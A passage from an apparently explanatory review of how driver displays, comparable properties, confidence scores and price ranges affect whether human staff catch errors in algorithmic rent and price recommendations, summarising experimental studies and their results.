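
To choose the highlights, Guo and colleagues first collected unaided guesses from other people about the same houses. They then estimated which factors contributed information to the model's predictions that was missing from those guesses, and highlighted a factor if using that information would be worth at least 25 cents of the participant's bonus. The highlighted display cut the error by just 5.31 points with a second model, which was about as accurate but used only the four facts that people understood. So the highlights seem to have helped by showing people where the model's predictions contained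 information that their own guesses lacked.

Highlighting a factor would help a leasing manager price many flats. If she doesn't know how fast similar flats are letting across town, highlighting that factor could stop her from overriding a sound recommendation. It wouldn't help with the roadworks, which she knows more about than the algorithm does. The researchers also built the information gap into the task, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

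Evidence from outside pricing is consistent with the plain SHAP results. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications. Showing them each factor's contribution did not make their decisions more accurate than other forms of AI help did.

### What people learn from the factors

Showing someone the factors behind a price may affect how they price the next flat, even if it leaves the current price unchanged. Bauer and colleagues studied this with 153 professionals from the German property industry. Few other experiments on these displays have involved people who know the market.

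The professionals estimated asking prices per square metre for real flats that differed in only three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how well the Green party did in the district. First, they used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or subtracted. Then they priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's price, or with the AI's price and SHAP contributions. Afterwards everyone set the sliders again without help. Nobody learned the true prices during the study.

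Experts who had seen the contributions changed their sliders by €299 on average. They moved them towards the displayed contributions, which had about 25 percentage points more weight in their final beliefs than in those of the other groups. Experts who had seen only the AI's price changed their sliders by €165, compared with €166 for those who had no help, so seeing the price alone had no measurable effect on their beliefs about what drives prices.

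The experts learned selectively. A contribution had about 50% more influence when it pointed in the same direction as the expert's earlier belief. When experts held a belief with high confidence, they gave the contribution a weight of roughly 0.45 if it agreed with them and 0.15 if it didn't. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not significant. This confirmation bias limits how much a driver display can help an experienced manager, because when she is confidently wrong, she will tend to discount the contribution that could correct her.

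The experts also applied the lesson where it didn't belong. At the end, each of them priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the contributions had credited strong Green districts with about €652 per square metre and marked down weak ones by about €613. These were the average estimates for Chemnitz:

| Shown earlier | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
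|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| AI's price only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| AI's price and contributions | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen the contributions, the gap between the two kinds of district was €2,952, more than twice what the display had shown for the western cities. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, so these averages come from small groups, and the result for strong Green districts is only weakly significant (p < 0.1). But the direction is consistent with people treating a driver display as a description of the market. The number of Green voters helped the model predict prices in two cities, although Green voters don't raise the value of a flat, and some experts seem to have taken this pattern for a general rule. Their price estimates were not significantly more or less accurate as a result.

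In another experiment by the same team, seeing an explanation did cost people money. The 607 lay participants decided whether to lend to strangers based on ten personal traits, such as patience and competitiveness. All of them saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and some also saw how much each trait had contributed to it. Those who saw the contributions made the profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only the prediction.

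The reason was underreliance. The display often showed competitiveness as a bad sign, which reinforced what participants already believed and made them too wary of it. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, people who saw the contributions refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% in the other group. The AI's prediction already took competitiveness into account, so these participants were in effect counting it twice. A manager could make the same mistake with "Floor, −$20" by taking off another $20 because the flat is on the ground floor. The participants who had seen the contributions still did worse after the researchers took the AI away, at 56.5% against 62.7% for the other group.

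The contributions shown in these studies described the model faithfully. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of incorrect explanations, though in a task very different from pricing. Its 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles, and the explanations were short texts written by a language model instead of lists of contributions. The AI's answers were always correct. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw a correct explanation, a third saw the answer with an incorrect explanation, and a control group had no AI. Then everyone classified six more buildings alone.

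| | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone, but the scores support this only weakly. The nine-point gap between correct and incorrect explanations is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085), and people who saw incorrect explanations sorted the buildings about as well as people who saw only the answers. Participants' own descriptions of the three styles are better evidence. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6% on these, against 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers, and that difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.046). The first group had learned some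 wrong reasons for assigning a building to a style.

Learning from the display can make a manager less useful as a check on the software, because her judgment is useful partly when she makes different mistakes from the model. If she has read "+$90 for high occupancy" on hundreds of flats, she may start to price occupancy that way herself, and then her price and the model's will tend to be wrong together. The rent she would have set without the software, which is the standard for calling a recommendation wrong, will also have moved towards the recommendation.

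Asking for her price first wouldn't entirely prevent this. In a pilot of their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each flat's price just before seeing the model's. People who had the clear two-factor version made first estimates closer to the model's price than other people did, probably because they had absorbed the $350,000 per bathroom from earlier flats. The researchers had to redesign the experiment to collect every first estimate before anyone had seen the model, which a firm can't do with a manager who has used the software for years.

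## Showing comparable properties or products

Comparables show what similar flats actually rent for, which is information from outside the model, while a driver display shows how the model calculated the recommended rent. Property professionals are also familiar with comparables, so a leasing manager may find it easier to judge three nearby flats than a line reading "High occupancy, +$90".

### How appraisers use comparables

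*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) breaks the standard method of valuing a home into four steps. The appraiser describes the property, finds recent sales of similar ones, adjusts each sale price for the differences, and reconciles the adjusted prices into one value.

The adjustments estimate what each comparable would fetch if it were just like the property being priced. Suppose tenants pay $1.50 a month for each extra square foot and $75 for a balcony, which the flat on the rent screen lacks. The three comparables then work out like this:

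| | Known rent | Compared with the flat | Adjustment | Adjusted rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | $2,050 | 60 sq ft smaller | +$90 | $2,140 |
| Flat B | $2,230 | 20 sq ft larger, has a balcony | −$30 − $75 | $2,125 |
| Flat C | $2,080 | 50 sq ft smaller | +$75 | $2,155 |

The mean is $2,140, the same as the recommended rent. The known rents differ by up to $180, and the adjusted rents by up to $30.

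The agreement among the adjusted rents is weaker evidence than it looks. At $1.00 a square foot, they would be $2,110, $2,135 and $2,130, even closer together but with a mean of $2,125. The adjustment rates have to come from market analysis. *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025), part of the rules of Fannie Mae, a company that buys American home loans, gives the example of an appraiser who applies $20 a square foot by rule of thumb when market analysis supports $100.

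Appraisers can give some sales more weight than others instead of taking a simple mean. Fannie Mae requires the value to fall within the range of the adjusted prices, and appraisers must explain which sales they gave the most weight. A manager who thinks Flat B is the closest match could reasonably choose a price nearer to $2,125.

### Adjusting along the model's own curve

Fixed rates are often too simple, since an extra 100 square feet may add more to the rent of a tiny flat than to that of a large one. *Comparables XAI* tested a display that lets the rate vary, against three simpler ones:

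- comparables only, with an average that gives more weight to the more similar ones;
- comparables with a linear regression, a single formula fitted to all of them;
- comparables with linear adjustments, at fixed rates estimated from how the model behaves near each comparable;
- comparables with "trace" adjustments, which change one attribute at a time and follow the model's own curve from the comparable to the property being priced.

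In one example trace, the house being priced had 910 square feet. The first comparable had 1,180 square feet and a known price of $600,000. Adjusting its size to 910 square feet lowered its price by $76,800. Raising its condition by one point added $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to downtown added $44,800, for an adjusted price of about $570,700. A second comparable had an adjusted price of $662,300, and the weighted average of the two was $620,200.

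The model's own prediction for the house was only $504,600. The gap may seem odd, because the adjustments come from the same model. But if the steps follow the model exactly, then

adjusted price = known price + (model's price for this house − model's price for the comparable)

which is the same as

adjusted price = model's price for this house + (known price − model's price for the comparable)

The last bracket is the model's error on the comparable, so an adjusted comparable is roughly the model's price corrected for its error on a similar house. In the example, the model underpriced the two comparables by $45,600 and $80,000, which is a good reason to suspect that $504,600 was also too low.

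In the main experiment, 330 people recruited online estimated house prices or salaries. Each person used one of the four displays, with one to four comparables per case, and gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. The researchers used the midpoint of this range as the person's estimate.

People shown trace adjustments made smaller errors than people shown the other displays (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three displays produced similar results. The researchers also scored how much probability each range implied at the true value, because narrower ranges would be no improvement if they missed the true value more often. Trace adjustments did best on this score too.

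Showing a second comparable reduced errors and narrowed the ranges. Adding a fourth increased errors again, so two or three seems best.

The experiment measured the accuracy of people's estimates, not whether they rejected wrong recommendations. It also had no group without comparables. People may have done better with trace adjustments partly because they copied the estimate on that display, which was more accurate than the estimates on the others. In a smaller study by the same team, one of 25 students described checking only that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the displayed price. Another became convinced after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the detailed steps.

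The researchers also interviewed five property professionals with an average of six years' valuation experience. All were willing to try AI tools, and they wanted the tools to justify a value with comparables and adjustments, as they do themselves. They liked changing one attribute at a time, but one objected that the in-between houses are hypothetical and have no market price, so building on them might add uncertainty. Another took a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable wasn't similar enough, a check a leasing manager could make in seconds. The interviews covered what professionals want, so they don't show whether the display would help them catch a bad price.

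### Why examples may engage people's own judgment

The best evidence on rejecting wrong AI answers comes from outside pricing. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people either judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 or pick a person's occupation from a biography. Most participants were highly educated and knew machine learning well.

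Participants judged 16 cases alone, and later judged the same 16 with an AI's prediction. For half of these they also saw how much each factor had contributed to the prediction. For the other half they saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was wrong on six of the 16.

| Correct answers | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
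| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with AI and factors | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with AI and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When the AI was right, people were more accurate with either factors or examples than they had been alone. When it was wrong, people who saw factors were less accurate than they had been alone, clearly for biographies (p < 0.01) and less certainly for incomes (p = 0.09). People who saw examples had no such drop. This pattern is consistent with examples helping people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the sample was small and Chen and colleagues call the numbers exploratory. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study is better for comparing the two displays with each other than for comparing either one with a bare recommendation.

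Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud as they worked and identified three reasons for overriding the AI. Some participants already had a strong view of the answer. Some disagreed with how the explanation treated a particular factor. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

Examples seem to have helped with all three. People could form a view of the case before turning to the examples, whereas highlighted words in a biography drew their attention immediately, and one participant complained that the highlights made them think less. People also found it more natural to compare two cases than to judge whether a factor deserved its weight. They sometimes learned something new from an example. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as two professors' biographies, and correctly rejected "teacher".

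Participants had the clearest warning when the AI had been wrong on both examples, which happened in 23 decisions. The AI was also wrong about the case in all 23, and participants gave the right answer in 20. In another 33 decisions, the AI was wrong about the case but had been right on both examples, and participants gave the right answer in only nine.

Much of the benefit therefore probably came from seeing the AI's mistakes. The rent screen's comparables show what Flat A rents for, but not the rent the model would have recommended for it, so a manager can't see that the model has been overpricing similar flats.

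Staff might not ask for a display of examples, even if it would help them. Of the 26 participants, ten preferred the examples and eleven preferred the factors, but seven of those eleven had done better with the examples.

### When the software chooses the comparables

A manager usually sees only a few of the flats the software could have shown her. Suppose two more flats, D and E, face a street the city is already digging up, and their adjusted rents are $2,040 and $2,060. They would be the most useful comparables for a flat that is about to have roadworks outside, and adding them would lower the mean from $2,140 to $2,104. But software with no data on roadworks can't identify them as more relevant than A, B and C. If it selects flats that support its recommended rent, it will leave them out.

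The choice of examples can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to classify chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia. Beside each X-ray, participants saw one normal example and one pneumonia example, but not the model's answer. They were right 79.1% of the time when the software chose the most similar example of each kind, and 90.0% of the time when it chose the most similar example of the kind the model had predicted and the least similar example of the other.

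The second method helped because it steered people towards the answers of a model that was right about 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues call the method persuasive and advise against using it in practice because it would probably cause overreliance. A pricing model is unlikely to be that accurate, so the same steering would lead staff to accept more of its mistakes.

The choice of examples may also explain a conflicting result from an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than factors did. Chen and colleagues point out that the study used only examples the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the most useful warning, a similar case that the model got wrong.

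People who choose their own comparables can slant them too. Eriksen and colleagues studied 8,533 foreclosed American homes that two appraisers had each valued within six months and that had not been altered in between. Only the second appraiser knew the price a buyer had agreed to pay.

| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| Average comparable above the agreed price, before adjustment | 67.7% of homes | 81.7% |
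| Average comparable above the agreed price, after adjustment | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| Final value exactly equal to the agreed price | 3.0% | 19.2% |

After a correction for local market changes, the second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average. When weighting the adjusted comparables equally would have put the value below the agreed price, appraisers who knew that price nearly always gave more weight to the expensive ones. *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019) identified this weighting as the main source of bias.

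Those appraisers had a reason to confirm the price, because a low valuation can make a sale fall through. A leasing manager has less at stake in a recommended rent. But she normally sees the recommended $2,140 before the comparables, and could easily decide that the best match is whichever flat supports it.

### When the same software priced the comparables

Three comparables are most convincing when their rents were set independently of the recommendation. If the landlords of A, B and C use the same software and accepted its rents, each known rent is the model's price for that flat. The error in the last bracket of the formula is then zero, and every comparable adjusted along the model's curve comes out at exactly the recommended rent. If the model overpriced the whole neighbourhood by $200, it would recommend $2,340 instead of $2,140, and the adjusted comparables would still match the recommendation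 exactly.

The tenants' decisions add some independent evidence. A signed lease, unlike an asking rent, shows that somebody was willing to pay the rent, though not how long the flat stood empty first.

More comparables won't fix the problem. Suppose each adjusted rent is typically off by $60. If the errors are independent, the average of three is typically off by $35 and the average of ten by $19. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n comparables is

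$60 × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n]

With a correlation of 0.8, that is $56 for three comparables and $54 for ten.

In American rental housing, price recommendations and the comparable rents shown to landlords may draw on the same data. In the RealPage case, the US Department of Justice alleged that the company also used landlords' confidential data to train its models. The proposed judgment describes a "Market Range Chart" that shows the lowest and highest market rents for a type of flat, based on other properties' prices. If many of those properties' landlords follow the same software's recommendations, the chart partly reflects the software's earlier output.

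Under the settlement, RealPage will stop using competitors' confidential information to calculate rents, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). That reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because publicly advertised rents can also come from the software.

A pricing error can also feed back into the algorithm through its training data. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) describe how buyers and sellers see an algorithm's price, which pulls the sale price towards it, and the sale then becomes data for the next version of the algorithm. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* found evidence of such a loop around the Zestimate, the home value that the property website Zillow publishes. Listings and sales responded to the Zestimate, and Zillow soon updated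 its estimates for both the home and its comparables. In simulations, however, disturbances faded fairly quickly. Errors in house prices may therefore shrink over time, but if a manager compares flats that the same software priced this week, those prices would still contain the error.

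## Showing confidence scores and price ranges

The confidence display gives a manager an estimate of how often the model is wrong and by how much, which she can't learn from seeing that three comparables agree. On the rent screen, this estimate is the 90% range from $2,040 to $2,240.

### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the recommendations it marks as 80% certain should be right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of an overconfident weather model. When the model puts the chance of rain at 90%, it rains only 70% of the time.

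The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely confidence scores match accuracy. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of recommendations with similar scores, weighted by group size. Suppose 300 recommendations have a score of 70% and 66% of them are right, while 200 have a score of 90% and 80% are right. The gaps are 4 and 10 points, so the error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10, or 6.4 points. Developers can reduce the error by replacing each score with the past accuracy of recommendations that had that score. Nizri and colleagues did this with a model that forecasts rain and cut its calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8.

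A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without helping a manager choose which price recommendations to override. If a model is right 80% of the time and the screen shows 80% beside every recommendation, the score is calibrated, but the manager can't use it to tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

Coverage is the equivalent of calibration for ranges. It is the share of ranges that contain the true value, which for a flat could be the rent it eventually lets for. If a manager prices 500 flats using 90% ranges that do have 90% coverage, about 50 of the rents will fall outside their ranges, and the manager can't tell from the screen which ones.

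Even a range that contains the right rent may not help her choose a price. For the flat beside the roadworks, she would have asked $2,060 and the software recommended $2,140. Both are inside the range, so the recommendation could be wrong even if the range is correct.

### How the software sets the width

One common method is conformal prediction, which uses the model's past errors to decide how wide a range should be, as *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) explains. For rents it could work like this:

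1. The developers train the model on some past leases and hold back others, say 99 flats.
2. The model prices those 99 flats, and the developers record how far each price was from the actual rent.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is $100.
4. Every new recommendation gets a range of $100 on either side, so $2,140 becomes $2,040 to $2,240.

If the new flat comes from the same mix as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With n held-back flats and a target coverage of C, the software uses the error ranked (n + 1) × C from the smallest, rounded up. This method works for any model, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

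The 90% is an average over all flats, though, and this basic method gives every flat a range of the same width, as *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) points out. Suppose 450 of the 500 flats are ordinary and 50 are penthouses. A range of $100 either side might contain the rent for 423 of the ordinary flats (94%) and 27 of the penthouses (54%). The ranges would then contain the rent for 450 of the 500 flats, or 90%, but miss it for nearly half of the penthouses.

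Developers can make the width vary by dividing each past error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about that case. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) does this for radiotherapy. The range becomes

recommended rent ± q × u

where u is the model's uncertainty about this flat and q is the 90th-percentile ratio from the held-back flats. If q is 2.5, an ordinary flat with a u of $40 gets $100 either side, and a penthouse with a u of $120 gets $300. The manager can now see which recommendations deserve more attention, provided that u is a good guide to where the model goes wrong.

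### When the market moves

*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the 90% guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable. Roughly, this means new flats must come from the same mix as the held-back ones, under the same conditions. A rental market can change enough within weeks to violate this assumption.

Suppose a large employer closes and rents in the district fall by $100 before any new leases reach the model's data. The model still recommends $2,140, and the range still extends $100 either way, because its width comes from errors the model made before the closure. If those errors were centred on zero, about 250 of the 500 rents will now fall outside their ranges instead of 50, nearly all of them below.

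Ranges that vary in width have the same weakness. When rents change but the flats don't, the flats still resemble the model's earlier data, so its uncertainty estimate stays low. Recalculating the width from recent leases would help, but only once enough flats had let at the new rents. Until then, high confidence means that a flat resembles those the model used to price well.

### An experiment with rents

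The experiment closest to the rent screen is by McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*. They asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from each flat's size and number of bedrooms. Participants gave an estimate, saw a model's price and then revised their answer. One group saw only the price. Four others also saw a curve that showed how likely the model considered each possible rent:

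- a narrow bell curve, equivalent to a 90% range of about $130 either side;
- a wide bell curve, equivalent to about $410 either side;
- a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rents;
- a curve with two peaks, and very little probability at the recommended rent itself.

People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model's price, which is sensible. But people who saw the wide curve or the two peaks ended up at least as close to it as people who saw only the price, although these curves should have warned them that the price was a poor guide.

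The difference between the five groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved from their first estimates (p = 0.17). McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand and treated the model's price as the true one, so participants had no wrong recommendations to catch. Still, the experiment suggests that some people take a display of uncertainty as a sign of careful work and trust the price more.

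### Who does better when the model is unsure?

Whether it helps to pick out low-confidence properties for review, as Clear Capital suggests, depends on the reviewers.

Suppose the software marks 100 flats as low-confidence, and the model's rents are right for 60 of them. Staff who price all 100 themselves would add 10 correct rents if they got 70 right, but lose 5 if they got only 55 right. The confidence score is the same, and equally well calibrated, in both cases.

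The weaker staff could still gain if they knew which of the 100 flats to price themselves. If their mistakes are independent of the model's, at least one of the two rents is right for 82 flats. But a confidence score of 60% on every flat can't help them find the ones where they are right and the model is wrong.

This helps explain a result from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They had 72 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so there were more hard cases than usual. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with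 65% for people alone.

When participants could see the AI's confidence scores, they switched to its answer more often if its confidence was over 80%, whereas without the scores they switched about equally often at every confidence level. Their final answers were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

People were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest, so they were like the staff who get 55 flats right. When the AI was very confident, they usually agreed with it already, so switching to its answer could correct few of theirs. Some participants knew the person's marital status, which the AI did not have, but this made no significant difference. Marital status may not have been very informative, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases by only about one point.

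The study also suggests that showing how much each factor contributed to a prediction is a poor substitute for showing a confidence score. Another nine participants saw these contributions, calculated with SHAP, instead of the AI's confidence. They switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low.

### Matching the score to the manager's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can prevent people from making the best decisions. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to accept as either the model's stated confidence or her own rises.

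To see how this can go wrong, suppose that a manager looks at 200 recommended rents and notes whether she is comfortable or doubtful about each. Then she sees the model's score. This is how many of the recommendations are sound:

| Score | She is doubtful | She is comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| 80% | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 recommendations marked 60% are sound, as are 80 of the 100 marked 80%. Her feelings also help predict which rents are sound. 80% of the rents she is comfortable with are sound, compared with 51% of those she doubts.

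But when she has doubts, she should accept the recommendations marked 60%, most of which are right, and override those marked 80%, most of which are wrong. She would then make 144 correct decisions out of 200. If she trusts higher scores more, as almost anyone would, she can do no better than accept everything and make 140. This reversal could arise if she doubts a flat that looks ideal in the data only when she has a strong reason, such as roadworks.

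Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call their solution human alignment. It requires that the model's chance of being right can fall only if its confidence or the person's confidence falls. They proved that if this holds, a person who trusts higher scores more can make the best possible decisions.

One way to achieve it is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the doubtful manager would see 56% instead of 60%, and 40% instead of 80%, and could safely follow the scores. But she would have to rate her own confidence on each of the forty flats she has to price before seeing its score. The proof also covers only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a recommended rent, not how far to move towards it.

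The evidence from real people is encouraging but modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed four tasks from an earlier dataset. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone in only one, recognising cities from photographs. That task had the best alignment, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025).

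Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. Then they saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three of the groups, but the researchers skewed the sample of cards that people saw to vary how closely the AI's confidence aligned with their own. When people first guessed the less likely color, those in the better-aligned groups switched more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

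A software vendor could adjust the confidence scores, but not what a manager already knows about a street. For a fourth group, the researchers recalibrated the AI to people's own confidence, which improved their final guesses by only about two percentage points.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A vendor could also state its model's overall accuracy instead of showing individual scores. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two more specific displays. In the study, 272 people judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each judged 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

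One group had no AI, and the other four saw its predictions. Of those four, one saw only the predictions, one also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, and one also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The last group saw both the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy on similar people, such as 82.5%. To calculate the accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model to sort cases by where the AI tended to make mistakes.

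The table shows how each extra display changed the odds that people accepted a prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A factor of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Display | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong but confident | AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
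| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the overall accuracy raised the odds of accepting right and wrong predictions by about the same factor, so it seems to have made people more willing to accept predictions without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

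Showing people either the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Both displays roughly doubled the odds that people accepted a correct prediction. Neither significantly changed how often people accepted wrong predictions overall, though they caught more errors when the figure shown was low and fewer when it was high.

The two effects roughly cancelled out partly because Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that half had low confidence figures and half had misleadingly high ones. After a sudden fall in rents, most of a pricing model's errors could have high confidence figures, and showing those figures might then make staff worse at catching the errors.

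A later article on the study, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), draws lessons for physicians, although the participants were members of the public. It describes showing accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 results support a weaker claim. People accepted more of these errors when they saw accuracy on similar cases than when they saw the prediction alone. The increase was smaller than with confidence scores, but not significantly so.

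Showing the model's accuracy on similar cases may still suit pricing better than showing only a score such as 78%, because a manager can check whether those cases are comparable to hers. If the screen shows that the model came within $50 of the final rent on 31 of the last 40 one-bedroom flats nearby, she can ask whether those flats were let before a local employer closed.

### Scores that are too high or too low

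Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence scores. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed and then saw an AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

People who saw the overconfident scores accepted 41% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 28% for those who saw calibrated scores. Only 26% of the people who saw overconfident scores noticed the overconfidence. The AI's help improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for those who saw calibrated scores. People who saw scores that were too low rejected more good advice, so their accuracy improved by only 6.5 points.

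Telling people that the confidence scores were miscalibrated didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the scores ran too high or too low and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters of the people shown miscalibrated scores now recognised that they were miscalibrated. Those shown overconfident scores accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, so their results were not significantly better.

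People may learn to correct the scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The dots were evenly split, so participants could judge only by the AI's confidence. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether the AI was right.

With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of the first ten trials correctly and 87% of the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers early on and 19% by the end. Another group had more trouble because the researchers had reversed the scores, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. In that group, 44% of people never learned the pattern well enough to be right more than 60% of the time.

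A leasing manager would learn much more slowly. In this experiment, feedback was immediate, and the scores were informative enough for a perfect observer to be right 97% of the time. The manager waits weeks to find out whether a flat lets, and never finds out what it would have earned at another rent. By the time she has learned how far to discount the scores, the market may have changed and the scores may need a different adjustment.

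Nizri and colleagues argue that calibrated scores need a correction of their own, because people don't perceive probabilities accurately. They use a standard formula from behavioural economics, in which p is the stated probability and w(p) is how likely it feels:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the figure given for Americans, a 90% probability feels like about 79% and a 10% probability feels like about 17%. So the corrected display shows 90% when the true probability is 79%.

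Participants in the test decided whether to cancel an outdoor event because of rain or whether to approve a loan. Their decisions followed the model's predictions more closely when calibration was combined with the correction, but not with calibration alone. Their reported trust in the model stayed about the same.

This correction is risky for pricing. It makes people follow the model more closely, which helps when they have a rain forecast and know nothing else about the weather. But a manager who knows about the roadworks should sometimes follow the model less. The corrected numbers are also deliberately miscalibrated, so a manager who tracked outcomes would find that recommendations marked 90% were right only 79% of the time.

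Calibrated scores may not be the best for training new staff. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) showed novices the predictions of one highly accurate AI in three ways and later tested them without the AI. The probabilities that best described the AI's accuracy were not necessarily the best for teaching the novices to judge their own accuracy.

### Ranges and warnings

A range gives less information than a full set of probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point about conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers that include the correct one at a guaranteed rate but don't show which answers are more credible. The range on the rent screen likewise doesn't show whether $2,050 or $2,140 is more likely, so a manager can use it to justify asking $2,050 or accepting $2,140 and moving on, whichever they already wanted to do.

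Prediction sets can help people choose between a few options. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with other sets that had the same coverage. Since coverage was equal, the benefit probably came from conformal sets reflecting the model's uncertainty about each case. This is a reason to prefer price ranges that widen when the model is less certain, although the experiment didn't involve prices.

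The most direct way to use uncertainty is to warn people only about doubtful cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with 210 people who judged whether an AI had placed the right piece in a puzzle. When the AI gave only its usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong placements and couldn't tell them from correct ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones. This corresponds to a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two, of about 1.0.

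The researchers could target those warnings accurately because they knew which placements were wrong. They also tried warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty, as a real product would have to. Given one wrong and one correct placement, the AI was less sure of the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People heeded these warnings too, but their decisions didn't improve.

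## Written explanations from language models

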